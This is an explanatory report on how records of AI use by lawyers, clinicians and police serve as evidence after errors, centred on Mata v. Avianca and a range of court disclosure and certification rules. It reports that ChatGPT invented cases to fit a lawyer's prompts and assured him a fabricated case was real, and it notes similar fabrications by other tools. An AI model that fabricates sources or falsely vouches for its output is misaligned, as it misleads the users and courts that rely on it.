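# Records of professionals' AI use as evidence after something goes wrong

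## What records show that a professional used AI

Professionals in law, policing, medicine and finance now draft documents with generative AI. Susskind (2026) wrote in *Discoverability of AI Data*, an article for a Nevada bar journal, that lawyers do so "routinely". When one of these documents turns out to be wrong, a court, an employer or a regulator may want to know whether AI helped write it and who checked it. They have to rely on whatever records survive, some of which exist because a rule requires them and others only because software happened to save them.

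### Mata v. Avianca

A federal court in New York faced this problem in 2023 and called the circumstances unprecedented. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, researched and wrote the response. He could not appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1.

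The brief cited decisions that did not exist. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find them, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, confirmed that it was not authentic. They established this without any record of AI use. Schwartz first mentioned ChatGPT in a sworn statement filed on May 25, twelve weeks after the brief, and on June 6 he attached his ChatGPT history to a second sworn statement.

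*Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel's opinion sanctioning the lawyers, goes through Schwartz's exchanges with ChatGPT in order, and they help explain how invented cases got into the brief. His first prompt told the chatbot to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy", meaning that the deadline for suing stops running while the airline is bankrupt. He had asked for an argument before asking what the law was. The reply supported this argument in general terms but cited no cases. He then typed "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated cases to fit. Schwartz did ask for the decisions themselves, but according to his June declaration, reprinted at length in the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, each request brought only what ChatGPT labelled a "brief excerpt".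 He put those excerpts into the brief without having the full text of any of the invented decisions.

The exchanges did not show when they took place, which mattered most for judging Schwartz's honesty. *Affidavit* (Schwartz, 2023), his May statement, included undated smartphone screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and was told that it was. He offered them as proof that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which Castel took as a strong suggestion that he had asked before filing something. In June, Schwartz said instead that he had asked only after the court's order of May 4 threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. The screenshots fit either account, and a timestamp would probably have settled whether he checked before filing and was fooled or checked only when it was too late.

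A chat history also cannot show that someone did no other research. Schwartz wrote in May that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, and he conceded only under questioning at the June 8 hearing that he had done no other research. The chat history could not show why he used a chatbot, either. His lawyers, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), wrote in *Memorandum of Law* that he did so because a billing error had cut off most of the firm's access to federal cases on Fastcase, the research database it paid for. They added that he did not remember seeing ChatGPT's first-use warnings before he relied on it.

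### From prompt to signature

The March 1 brief went through the steps that most AI-assisted documents go through, and each step could have left a record with somebody.

| Step | Record that could exist | Who would hold it | What the court had in Mata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Saved chat or other log | The user; the AI company | Chat history, from Schwartz |
| Source material | Search history; list of files the AI opened | The user or firm; the database or AI company | Testimony about a failed Fastcase search |
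| Original draft | The AI's text before any person edited it | The user; the AI company | Excerpts inside the chat history |
| Edits | Saved versions of the document | The firm | Nothing its findings rely on |
| Review | Comments, a checklist, a sign-off | The reviewer; the firm | LoDuca's testimony |
| Signature | The signed filing | The court; both sides | The filed brief |

An activity log is a record of an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions, including its use of tools such as web search. A saved chat is a simple example. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper about AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, defines activity logs more narrowly, as records of "certain inputs and outputs", so somebody has to choose which ones to record. The paper also points out that the deployer (the organisation using the system in its work) and the supplier of a tool could each keep a log,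 and that the two logs would be useful for different things.

A log's retention period is how long someone must keep it, or does keep it, before deleting it. Under "zero data retention", the AI's provider (the company that develops or supplies it) stores no prompts or outputs, with exceptions that vary by company, so the user's own copy may be the only one. In a memorandum of December 3, 2026, the US Justice Department told prosecutors to assess whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people instructed the AI to do and what it then did, and whether the company can justify zero data retention (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memorandum doesn't prescribe a way of keeping records, but companies that might face prosecutors have an obvious reason to treat it as advice.

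Schwartz gave ChatGPT only questions, but people now often give AI systems files too, which makes it harder to establish what source material was used. In a trademark case in Kansas, Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, gave OpenAI's Codex program access to a folder holding Airbnb's confidential documents. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files never left his own drive, but he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. A magistrate judge ruled on December 2, 2026 that access to the folder counted as submission (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Someone who gives a program access to a whole folder may not know which files it read, and if the program doesn't log them, there may be no record.

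The original draft and the later edits are most useful together, because the difference between them shows what the person contributed. Software can preserve both in an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who did what to a document or system. A word processor's version history is a simple example. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *audit log* broadly as "a chronological record of system activities". *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for a more demanding record, in which any later tampering is detectable and approvals and waivers are listed alongside technical events.

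Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for records with an invented clinic whose AI assistant drafts visit notes. Months after the rollout, the clinic's safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, many of them from visits where the clinician had used the assistant. To find out whether the assistant contributed to the delays, reviewers would need to know which version was running, what standing instructions it had, and how often clinicians accepted its text almost unchanged. In many real deployments, Ojewale and colleagues write, those details are scattered across the vendor's documents, the settings of the health-record system, engineers' tracking tools and email threads. Schwartz had used a single account on his own, so his records fitted into an exhibit, but a hospital's would not.

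The least documented step in Mata was the review of the brief. LoDuca testified that he had read it for "flow" and grammar and had looked up none of the cases, which the court learned only because it put him under oath. A court was still relying on a lawyer's account of his review in 2026, when the New Mexico Supreme Court held Stephen Aarons in contempt over a brief prepared with ChatGPT for a murder appeal. The brief contained testimony from "wholly fabricated witnesses", and the order relies on Aarons's admission that he verified neither the facts nor the law before signing, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes the case as one of a growing number.

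The next kind of record is a certification, a signed statement that someone has checked the work, whether or not it mentions AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper certifies that its legal arguments have a basis, to the best of their belief, formed "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". LoDuca certified this without making any inquiry. A disclosure statement is a person's own declaration that they used AI in a piece of work. It doesn't show that they checked the work, since a lawyer can truthfully disclose that AI wrote a brief without having read it. Rule 11 did not require disclosure, but even before the sanctions hearing, a federal judge in Texas had ordered lawyers to file certificates about generative AI. *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023), from the law firm Hinshaw, links that order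 to Mata.

### Who gets to see the records

Schwartz produced his chats himself, as part of his defence. An opponent usually has to request such records during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant records from the other, and they may not exist by then. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling about an expert witness whose team had used AI prompts to pick the documents she would review. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and so fell under the federal rule on what parties must disclose, but nobody had kept a complete set of them.

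Privilege, a legal rule that keeps certain communications or analyses out of evidence, is the main ground for refusing to hand over records, but it may not cover a conversation with a chatbot. In February 2026, Judge Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could inspect a criminal defendant's written exchanges with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, had a better claim than most. According to Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026), the judge accepted that he had been preparing for litigation, had put in information from his lawyers and had passed the results back to them. His claim of attorney-client privilege still failed because Claude is not an attorney. A separate claim under the rule that protects work prepared for a lawsuit also failed. Heppner was a client using Claude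 on his own, so a court might be more willing to protect a lawyer's prompts. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* also cites *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a decision that did protect AI-assisted work prepared for a case. Professionals therefore cannot yet be sure that their prompts will stay private.

### Responsibility, causes and counts

People want these records to assign responsibility, find a cause, or count how often something happens. A record that suits one of these purposes may not suit the others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates the study of a single failure from the search for patterns across many, and finds no consensus about what incident reports are supposed to achieve. Some investigators refuse to assign blame. Under the rule on the *Nature of investigation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the US National Transportation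 Safety Board does not investigate accidents to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame".

LoDuca's signature on the March 1 brief worked well for assigning responsibility. It tied him to a document he had not written, and the court imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on him, Schwartz and the firm. The signature would have misled anyone looking for the cause, since LoDuca had no part in the research. It is also useless for counting briefs written with AI, because it looks the same on a brief written without AI.

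Schwartz's chat history is the best evidence of how the false cases came about, although a firm trying to prevent a repeat would also want to know about the Fastcase billing error. (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sets out that investigating an AI agent's failure would take system documentation and tool information as well as logs.) The chats were much weaker evidence of responsibility. The court could sanction Schwartz only if he had acted in bad faith, and his prompts are consistent with plain ignorance. Judge Castel found bad faith largely because Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet, and had then given the court misleading and conflicting accounts.

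The AI Incident Database's page *Steven A. Schwartz* lists Mata as Incident 541, with 58 reports and a three-sentence summary. The page dates it May 4, 2023, when the court issued its order, rather than March 1, when the brief was filed. This is enough to count the case, but the total is unreliable. It omits fake citations that nobody caught, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the same database, warns that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Schwartz's firm submitted six invented decisions to the court in two separate filings, and Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures as an unsolved problem. Calculating a rate would also require the number of briefs that lawyers wrote with ChatGPT that spring without mishap, which no record of this case could supply. A one-line disclosure statement on every filing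 would help more with that than any number of chat histories, if lawyers filled it in honestly, but it would reveal almost nothing about why a particular brief went wrong.

There are five competing views on what professionals should have to record. Some courts and lawmakers want professionals to disclose their AI use, so that whoever relies on the work knows to check it more carefully. Opponents of special rules would hold professionals responsible for the finished work whatever tools they used, as Rule 11 already does for lawyers. People who doubt that professionals will disclose their AI use want software to log it automatically. Others want to keep fewer records, because an opponent in a lawsuit can demand any prompt that still exists. Still others would follow aviation and let people report failures confidentially, because they expect more reports when nobody can use a report against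 the person who made it.

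## The case for declaring AI use

Judges who require lawyers to declare their AI use mainly want someone to check the work before the court relies on it. In *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025), Paul Crampton, then Chief Justice of Canada's Federal Court, said his court wanted declarations "so that the other side would know, and could maybe pay more attention" to citations and evidence. Lawyers ordinarily assume that the cases their opponents cite exist. Crampton suggested in CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* that a declaration would make them look at each citation much more carefully. Avianca's lawyers had no such warning and had to work out for themselves why they couldn't find *Varghese*.

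This benefit shrinks as AI use spreads. Crampton said that when speakers at legal conferences ask who is using AI, more than half the room raise their hands. If all those lawyers declared it, their opponents would be on alert for most filings and would have little help deciding which to check first.

Other judges hope that a declaration will change what the signer does. In January 2026 the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida, which covers Miami-Dade County, began requiring anyone who used generative AI on a filing to certify that they had verified its facts and citations. In the order, *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*, Chief Judge Ariana Fajardo Orshan cited an appeals court decision for the view that judges "should not have to parse case citations" to find out whether cases exist. A lawyer about to sign such a statement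 might well look the cases up. But the order cites no evidence that this happens, and Rule 11 did not make LoDuca check the brief in Mata. A statement that mentioned AI might at least have made him ask Schwartz where the cases came from.

Declarations could also show a court how much AI-written material it receives. Canada's Federal Court told lawyers in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) that it wanted to understand "the role AI has played" in their documents. It cannot yet, because by Crampton's count only "three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 declared any AI use.

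The Canadian notice also contains an argument about people without lawyers. Lawyers already owe duties to the court that self-represented people do not. The court thought it unfair to put AI duties on self-represented people alone while lawyers relied on their existing ones, so it applied a single rule to everyone.

### From one order to hundreds

Judge Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first of these orders in 2023. The order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, required lawyers to attest either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human being had checked any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. He reasoned that AI systems "make stuff up" and, unlike lawyers, have sworn no oath to set their prejudices aside.

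Starr's order was a weaker disclosure rule than it looks. He said he would strike filings from any lawyer who did not certify that they had read his requirements and accepted responsibility under Rule 11, whether or not AI had drafted anything. A lawyer could sign that without revealing whether they had used AI. A later version, quoted in Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?*, required people to file the certificate when they first appeared in a case. It covered what AI "will be" used to draft, so they were making a promise about briefs that had not been written yet.

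The judges who followed Starr disagreed about what people should declare. By early 2024, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), one Ohio judge had banned all AI except legal search engines, while a judge on the US Court of International Trade required disclosure only for text drafted with generative AI. Many orders also use "AI" and "generative AI" interchangeably. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that Westlaw and Lexis, the main legal research services, have used AI to order search results for decades, so a lawyer told to disclose any "use of AI" may be using it without knowing.

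Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* estimates that "hundreds" of state and federal judges have issued rules or guidance on AI since Starr. Far fewer require disclosure. The law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, lists 688 entries on AI used for filings or drafting. Of these, 145 are labelled "Requires Disclosure and/or Verification", 357 urge caution and five prohibit AI. Even 145 overstates the number of disclosure rules, because the label includes rules that require only verification and the tracker counts court decisions as well as rules. In the New York listings, for example, a single rule by Judge Vernon Broderick produces three entries with that label, one for the rule and two for decisions applying it.

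### Three approaches in the courts

Broderick is a judge in the federal court that heard Mata. His rule took effect on October 29, 2025, and appears in the court's published civil practices (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). The table lists it with the Canadian notice and the two January 2026 orders from Miami-Dade and Broward counties in Florida. *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence* (Marbut, 2026) quotes the Broward order.

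| Rule | What triggers it | What the filer must state | Where the statement goes | Penalties named in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Broderick | Generative AI used in "preparation"; a further duty if used in "drafting" | That they used AI; for drafting, also that they verified the AI-drafted parts | The certification goes in the document; the court also has a model form | Sanctions, striking the document, other remedies |
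| Miami-Dade, January 2026 | Any generative AI used in preparing a filing | That they used it, verified all facts and citations, and accept responsibility | On the filing, at the end or above the signature | Striking the filing, denial of the request, fines, contempt, referral to the Florida Bar |
| Broward, January 2026 | AI used in research, drafting, filing or discovery requests | Which tool they used, and that they verified all citations and AI-drafted language | On the face of the document | Contempt, striking or dismissal, fines or legal fees, referral to the Florida Bar |
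| Canadian Federal Court | Content that AI generated directly, in a role like a "co-author" | That AI generated content, and in which paragraphs if not throughout | First paragraph | None |

All four put the statement into the court's own file, where it is more likely to survive than a chat history.

Broderick's two triggers apply to different uses of AI. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to find weaknesses in an argument, and then writes the brief unaided, has used AI in preparation and need only disclose it. If the chatbot's sentences go into the brief, the lawyer must also certify that someone has verified them. The only exemption is for information gathered with AI embedded in legal search engines such as Westlaw. Law firms have read the rule more generously. Greenberg Traurig tells lawyers they need no certification when using a generative AI tool for research, and Ropes & Gray suggests that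 even the duty to disclose may not extend to research. But under the rule's wording, someone who researched a brief in ChatGPT, as Schwartz did, would have to disclose it.

The distinction disappears in the court's model form, *Certificate Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Everyone who fills it in states that they, or someone they supervise, used an AI tool in "preparing" the filing. They then tick a box to show whether they reviewed the filing themselves, had someone else review it, or filed it with no review, which the form labels a violation. Three blank lines follow for the steps they took to verify the citations and facts. The form has no space for the tool's name, the passages it wrote or the prompts. It is still a much better record of checking than the Florida statements, whose signers only had to adopt a standard sentence.

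The two Florida orders came from neighbouring courts in the same month, but only Broward's required lawyers to identify "the specific tool used". In May 2026 the two courts issued what WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026) called matching orders. The new Miami-Dade order, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*, applied only when a filing contained content that AI had drafted or generated. It exempted routine research on AI legal research platforms, cite-checking, and edits for grammar or clarity. The statement it required did not have to name the tool.

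That order lasted 27 days. On May 28 the Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) barred the state's courts from requiring AI disclosure or certification, effective June 15. The Supreme Court called the local orders "reasonable" but objected to a "patchwork" of different duties. Instead, everyone who signs a filing in Florida now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI.

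Canada's Federal Court tried harder than the others to define how much AI use must be declared. Lawyers need not declare AI that only suggested changes or criticised a draft, if a person considered the suggestions and made the changes by hand. The court's sample declaration says that AI "was used to generate content in this document at paragraphs 20-30". Because this kind of declaration identifies particular passages, it would help opponents decide what to check even if every lawyer used AI. It includes no promise that anyone has checked those paragraphs, although the court urges lawyers to check them in its notice. The court also promised not to hold a declaration, in itself, against the person who makes it.

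The notice names no penalty, but the court has since imposed one. In June 2025 an associate judge ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally for failing to disclose AI use, and Crampton warned that larger sums and contempt proceedings could follow. The court caught that lawyer because his filing contained two fake citations. Broderick likewise suspected a self-represented litigant in *Peak v. Maraj-Petty* because of "persistent misquotes". A lawyer who uses AI and doesn't disclose it, but gets every citation right, is unlikely to face a penalty under any of these rules, so the penalties fall mostly on people whose filings contain errors that a court could already punish under Rule 11 or its local equivalent.

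### Patients and police reports

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when they use generative AI to produce messages about the patients' clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and instructions for reaching a human. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt. The disclaimer goes at the start of a letter or email and stays on screen throughout an online chat. The state's medical boards handle violations by doctors, and facilities face enforcement under their licensing laws.

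California's AB 3030 does not require a disclaimer if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the message. Most of the court rules, by contrast, require people to declare AI-written text even if they have checked it. California's exemption makes sense if the disclaimer is meant as a warning, since patients most need to know about messages that no clinician has seen. But it makes the disclaimer a poor record of AI use. If a patient is harmed after following an unlabelled message, the message won't show whether a clinician wrote it or approved an AI draft after a few seconds' reading.

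Texas has no such exemption for diagnosis. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnostic purposes must tell patients and must review the AI-generated records. The law does not prescribe any wording or place for the disclosure, so the only record might be a line in a consent form, or there might be none if the practitioner told the patient in conversation and nobody wrote it down. Civil penalties start at $5,000 for a negligent violation. Since January 2026, a broader Texas law, HB 149, has required providers who use AI in a patient's care to disclose it by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The state attorney general enforces HB 149 and must give a provider 60 days to fix a violation before seeking a penalty.

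The stakes are higher for police reports because prosecutors may rely on them to charge someone. In 2025, Utah State Senator Stephanie Pitcher proposed a law requiring police to disclose their use of AI. Several Utah police departments had already tested or bought Draft One, a product from the body-camera maker Axon that writes a report from the camera's audio. Pitcher told a committee that her bill, SB 180, would set "certain minimum standards", according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah lawmaker wants police to disclose when they use artificial intelligence* (2025). Mark Moffat, who spoke for criminal defence lawyers, said "We want to know if it is being used", in testimony quoted in Popular Science's *Utah bill would require cops to disclose AI-authored police reports*. He also wanted to know whether an officer had checked the AI's summary of an interview against what the person said.

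SB 180 passed unanimously, as Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025) reported, and took effect in May 2025. The enacted text, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers any written police report or other law enforcement record created "wholly or partially" with generative AI. The report must contain a disclaimer that it includes AI-generated content and the author's certification that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. The only penalty in the text for officers who don't comply is possible discipline by the head of their agency.

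The law does not require officers to explain how they use AI, although the Utah News Dispatch article described the bill as making them disclose "when and how" they use it. A defence lawyer who reads the disclaimer cannot tell which sentences came from the officer's memory and which from the software. This matters in cross-examination, where the lawyer will want to know whether the officer saw what the report describes. California's SB 524 goes further by making police agencies keep the AI's first draft.

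Pitcher tried to add to the law with a second bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). It would have made agencies publish which safeguards their AI tools offered and whether officers had to use them. Its examples of safeguards included requiring a minimum amount of human editing before an officer could finish a report, and inserting obvious errors into a draft, presumably to catch officers who don't read it. Publishing this information would have helped an investigator decide how far to trust an officer's certification. The bill passed the Senate 28–0 but did not pass the House, according to FastDemocracy.

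### What an investigator could learn from a declaration

One way to compare these statements is to apply them to Mata. If the March 1 brief had carried the Miami-Dade wording, the court and Avianca would have known from the start, instead of twelve weeks later, that AI had helped to prepare it. Avianca's lawyers would probably have guessed much sooner why they could not find the cases. LoDuca would also have signed a claim that he had verified every citation. That claim would have been plainly false and would have given Judge Castel more direct evidence of bad faith.

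The Broward wording would have added the name ChatGPT, which tells an investigator which company might still hold the conversation. Some other judges also require the tool's name, and an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia requires filers to give it under penalty of perjury. A Canadian declaration would have identified the paragraphs containing the invented cases. Broderick's form would have required LoDuca to describe how he had checked the cases, so he would have had to admit that he hadn't or make something up.

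None of these statements would have explained how the false cases came about, and the court needed Schwartz's prompts for that. A declaration also would not give the version of ChatGPT, the text it produced before anyone edited it, or the time of each exchange. The medical and police disclaimers contain even less, since a reader learns only that AI produced some or all of the text.

A declaration also doesn't show that the work is sound. In *Perez v. Evans*, which Broderick decided a month before his rule took effect, a man representing himself noted seventeen times that he was using ChatGPT to write his objections, but they still contained invented citations and quotations. Broderick called such errors "a tremendous waste" of time but imposed no sanctions, partly because the man had been open about using ChatGPT. If other judges do the same, lawyers and litigants will have some reason to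 declare their AI use honestly.

A document with no declaration is even harder to interpret. Most of these rules require a statement only from people who used AI, so its absence could mean that they didn't use it, that they forgot to declare it, that an exemption applied or that they hid it. Two New York state judges, Nancy Bannon and Aaron Maslow, avoid this ambiguity in motions by requiring a certification with every submission, according to Greenberg Traurig. It must state either that nobody used generative AI to draft the submission or that someone reviewed and approved all the AI-generated text. Those who used AI must also name the program and the passages it drafted. This adds paperwork even for lawyers who never use AI. But if invented cases appear in a brief whose author certified that no AI was involved, the court has a specific signed claim to test.

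## The case against special disclosure rules

Opponents of these orders argue that a professional who signs a piece of work already answers for everything in it, so naming the tool adds nothing. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) made this case in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, less than three months after Judge Starr's order. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown, both professors of computer science, called the judges' reaction understandable but thought existing rules already prohibited what Schwartz and LoDuca had done.

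Grossman and colleagues' main example is Rule 11. A lawyer who files a citation from ChatGPT without looking it up has not made a reasonable inquiry, and the court can sanction both the lawyer and the firm. Rule 26(g) requires a similar certification for the papers that parties exchange in discovery, which Rule 11 doesn't cover. Lawyers also have professional duties of competence and of candour towards the court, and a judge can report a lawyer who breaches them to the licensing body. Grossman and colleagues tell lawyers who cite non-existent cases, "It does not matter if GenAI told you so." They found it hard to imagine what one judge's order would add for someone whom all these rules and duties had failed to deter.

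That argument is a good response to judges who hope a declaration will make lawyers check their work. But it doesn't address Chief Justice Crampton's aim of warning the other side, because a Rule 11 signature doesn't show whether a lawyer used AI.

Grossman and colleagues also complained that lawyers could not tell what the orders covered. They asked whether a lawyer who edits a brief with Grammarly has to disclose it. A New York bill, A.8546, raises the same problem. It would require a separate affidavit with anything "drafted with the assistance of generative artificial intelligence". In *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, Paykin (2026) reads the bill's definition as covering Google Translate, predictive text on a phone and the software that makes a scanned exhibit searchable.

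Better-drafted rules could exclude phone keyboards, and Canada's Federal Court already exempts AI that only suggests changes. The lawyer Carolyn Elefant, whom Paykin quotes, posed the harder question of whether a lawyer has used AI if she accepts its wording at first and later rewrites nearly all of it. No definition of AI would settle that, because the answer depends on how much of the AI's text must remain for it to count as use.

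Another objection is that disclosure rules discourage people from using helpful tools. Two federal judges in California, Araceli Martínez-Olguín and Peter Kang, advised lawyers to keep every prompt they used for a filing. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, Grossman predicted that lawyers would respond by saying "Just don't use it". She offered no evidence that they had, and many lawyers have since started using AI. Standing orders on AI may have slowed them a little, but only about 2% of federal district and magistrate judges had issued one by February 2024, so most lawyers could have ignored the issue.

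The worry about people without lawyers is more serious, since a free chatbot may be the only help they can get. Daniel Linna, who teaches law and technology at Northwestern University, told Law360 that banning AI takes a valuable resource from people who can't afford a lawyer and don't qualify for legal aid. He suggested that judges check these people's citations. But a disclosure rule is much milder than a ban, and Grossman and colleagues saw "no problem" with making self-represented people disclose whether they had any help with drafting. Such a rule would apply to them but not to lawyers, an arrangement Canada's Federal Court rejected as unfair.

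### Courts that relied on the signature

Grossman and colleagues recommended that any court wanting a rule should ask for public comment and then adopt one rule for all its judges. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, tried this. Its draft rule would have made lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a document or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, including the legal analysis. Some lawyers who commented thought the change unnecessary and others thought it too weak, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Elefant warned that the rule would intrude on work product, the material that lawyers prepare for a case and can usually keep from their opponents.

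In June 2024 the court decided not to adopt the rule "at this time". It reminded lawyers of their existing duties and added that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense" (quoted in Paykin).

In June 2023 Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, ordered parties who used generative AI for research or drafting to name the tool and explain how they used it. The order said he would still presume that filers, as "living, breathing, thinking human beings", had read every case they cited. Law360 reported that he withdrew the order almost a year later, having found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. His opinion carries some weight because he had worked under a disclosure rule, although "slightly burdensome" is a mild complaint. Paykin writes that most of the early federal orders have since lapsed or become narrower. Other judges have kept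 issuing them, however, including Judge Broderick in 2025.

New York's state courts adopted this argument as official policy. Their advisory committee on AI began by asking whether a rule was necessary, and compared bans, disclosure rules and certifications, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). The committee preferred a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026).

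The resulting policy, Part 161, took effect on June 1, 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) explains that lawyers and parties "should not be required" to disclose AI use because their duties "already apply to all submissions". It also offers judges an optional model rule under which anyone who used AI and signs a paper certifies that they have carefully reviewed it and that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Judges can still write their own rules, so a lawyer in New York may face one that requires disclosure.

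A.8546 would reverse this policy by statute. Paykin points out that the bill sets no penalty and assigns nobody to enforce it. The bill would therefore create more legal risk for lawyers who file the affidavit than for those who leave it out, since only filing a knowingly false affidavit could lead to a perjury charge.

Some opposition in New York was also about attracting business. In 2025 an advisory council for the state's Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, proposed its own rule, which had no disclosure requirement. *A Tool to Locate but Not Analyze* (2025) quotes the council's view that companies and their lawyers "would respond negatively" to "unnecessary disclosure or certification requirements". The statewide committee recommended against the proposal, mainly because it wanted any such rule to apply in every court.

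On October 31, 2026, the New York State Bar Association approved its 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guidelines explain how existing duties apply to AI and don't amend the state's professional rules, according to Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026). Most of them cover familiar subjects such as competence, fees, confidentiality and supervision, but one deals with AI systems that have authority to act, which has no obvious precedent in older ethics guidance.

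### Ontario's certificate

Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure require every factum, the written argument that a party files, to include a signed certificate that doesn't mention AI. Under rule 4.06.1, the signer certifies that they are satisfied that every authority cited in the factum is authentic. The rule presumes that an authority is authentic if it was published on a court or government website, by a commercial publisher of court decisions, or on CanLII, a free database of Canadian law. Signers therefore know to find each case in one of those places.

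Everyone makes the same statement, so the certificate doesn't show who used AI. A lawyer doesn't have to decide whether Grammarly counts as AI, or worry that a judge will read an AI-assisted factum with more suspicion. The certificate also covers false citations that have nothing to do with AI, such as those copied from a colleague's careless notes. Florida's statewide rule of 2026 has the same advantages.

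If LoDuca had filed the March 1 brief under Ontario's rule, he would have had to certify that he was satisfied *Varghese* was authentic. That certification is more specific than the general one he made under Rule 11, and it might have prompted him to look the case up. But he could also have signed it without checking because he trusted Schwartz.

The certificate covers only part of what can go wrong. A lawyer could truthfully sign it for a factum that cites a real case for something the court never held. It also would not have covered the invented witnesses in Stephen Aarons's murder appeal, because it applies only to authorities.

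### When the same tool fails twice

Courts can punish false citations without special AI rules. In January 2026, a New York appeals court used the state's ordinary sanctions rule against a lawyer and a client whose filings contained 23 fabricated cases. Colorado suspended another lawyer for a year and a day under its existing professional rules. Paykin cites both cases as evidence that the current system works.

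It works as punishment, but the evidence that it deters people is poor. Grossman expected in early 2024 that fake citations would disappear as lawyers learned what AI could not do. By July 2026, Paykin reports, a database kept by Damien Charlotin had identified more than 1,394 cases worldwide in which legal filings contained material fabricated by AI. New York's committee called reports of such filings "surprisingly persistent". Disclosure orders multiplied over the same period, so the total doesn't support them either. The total could also rise even if each lawyer became more careful, because more lawyers using AI would produce more errors.

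A deeper problem is that a signature, like LoDuca's in Mata, doesn't record how an error arose. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers from Morgan & Morgan, a large injury firm, for citing eight fabricated cases generated by the firm's in-house AI tool, MX2.law. The lawyers had a duty to check the citations whichever tool they used. But anyone trying to prevent a repeat would want to know which other briefs were written with the tool's help, and the signatures on those briefs don't show that.

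The difficulty grows when many firms buy the same product. Suppose an update makes a research tool attach invented quotations to real cases, and ten lawyers in ten courts file briefs containing them. Each court could correctly find that the lawyer in front of it had failed to check the quotations. The courts would have little reason to share their findings, and the supplier might hear about only a few of the failures. Errors that lawyers caught before filing would not appear in any court's records.

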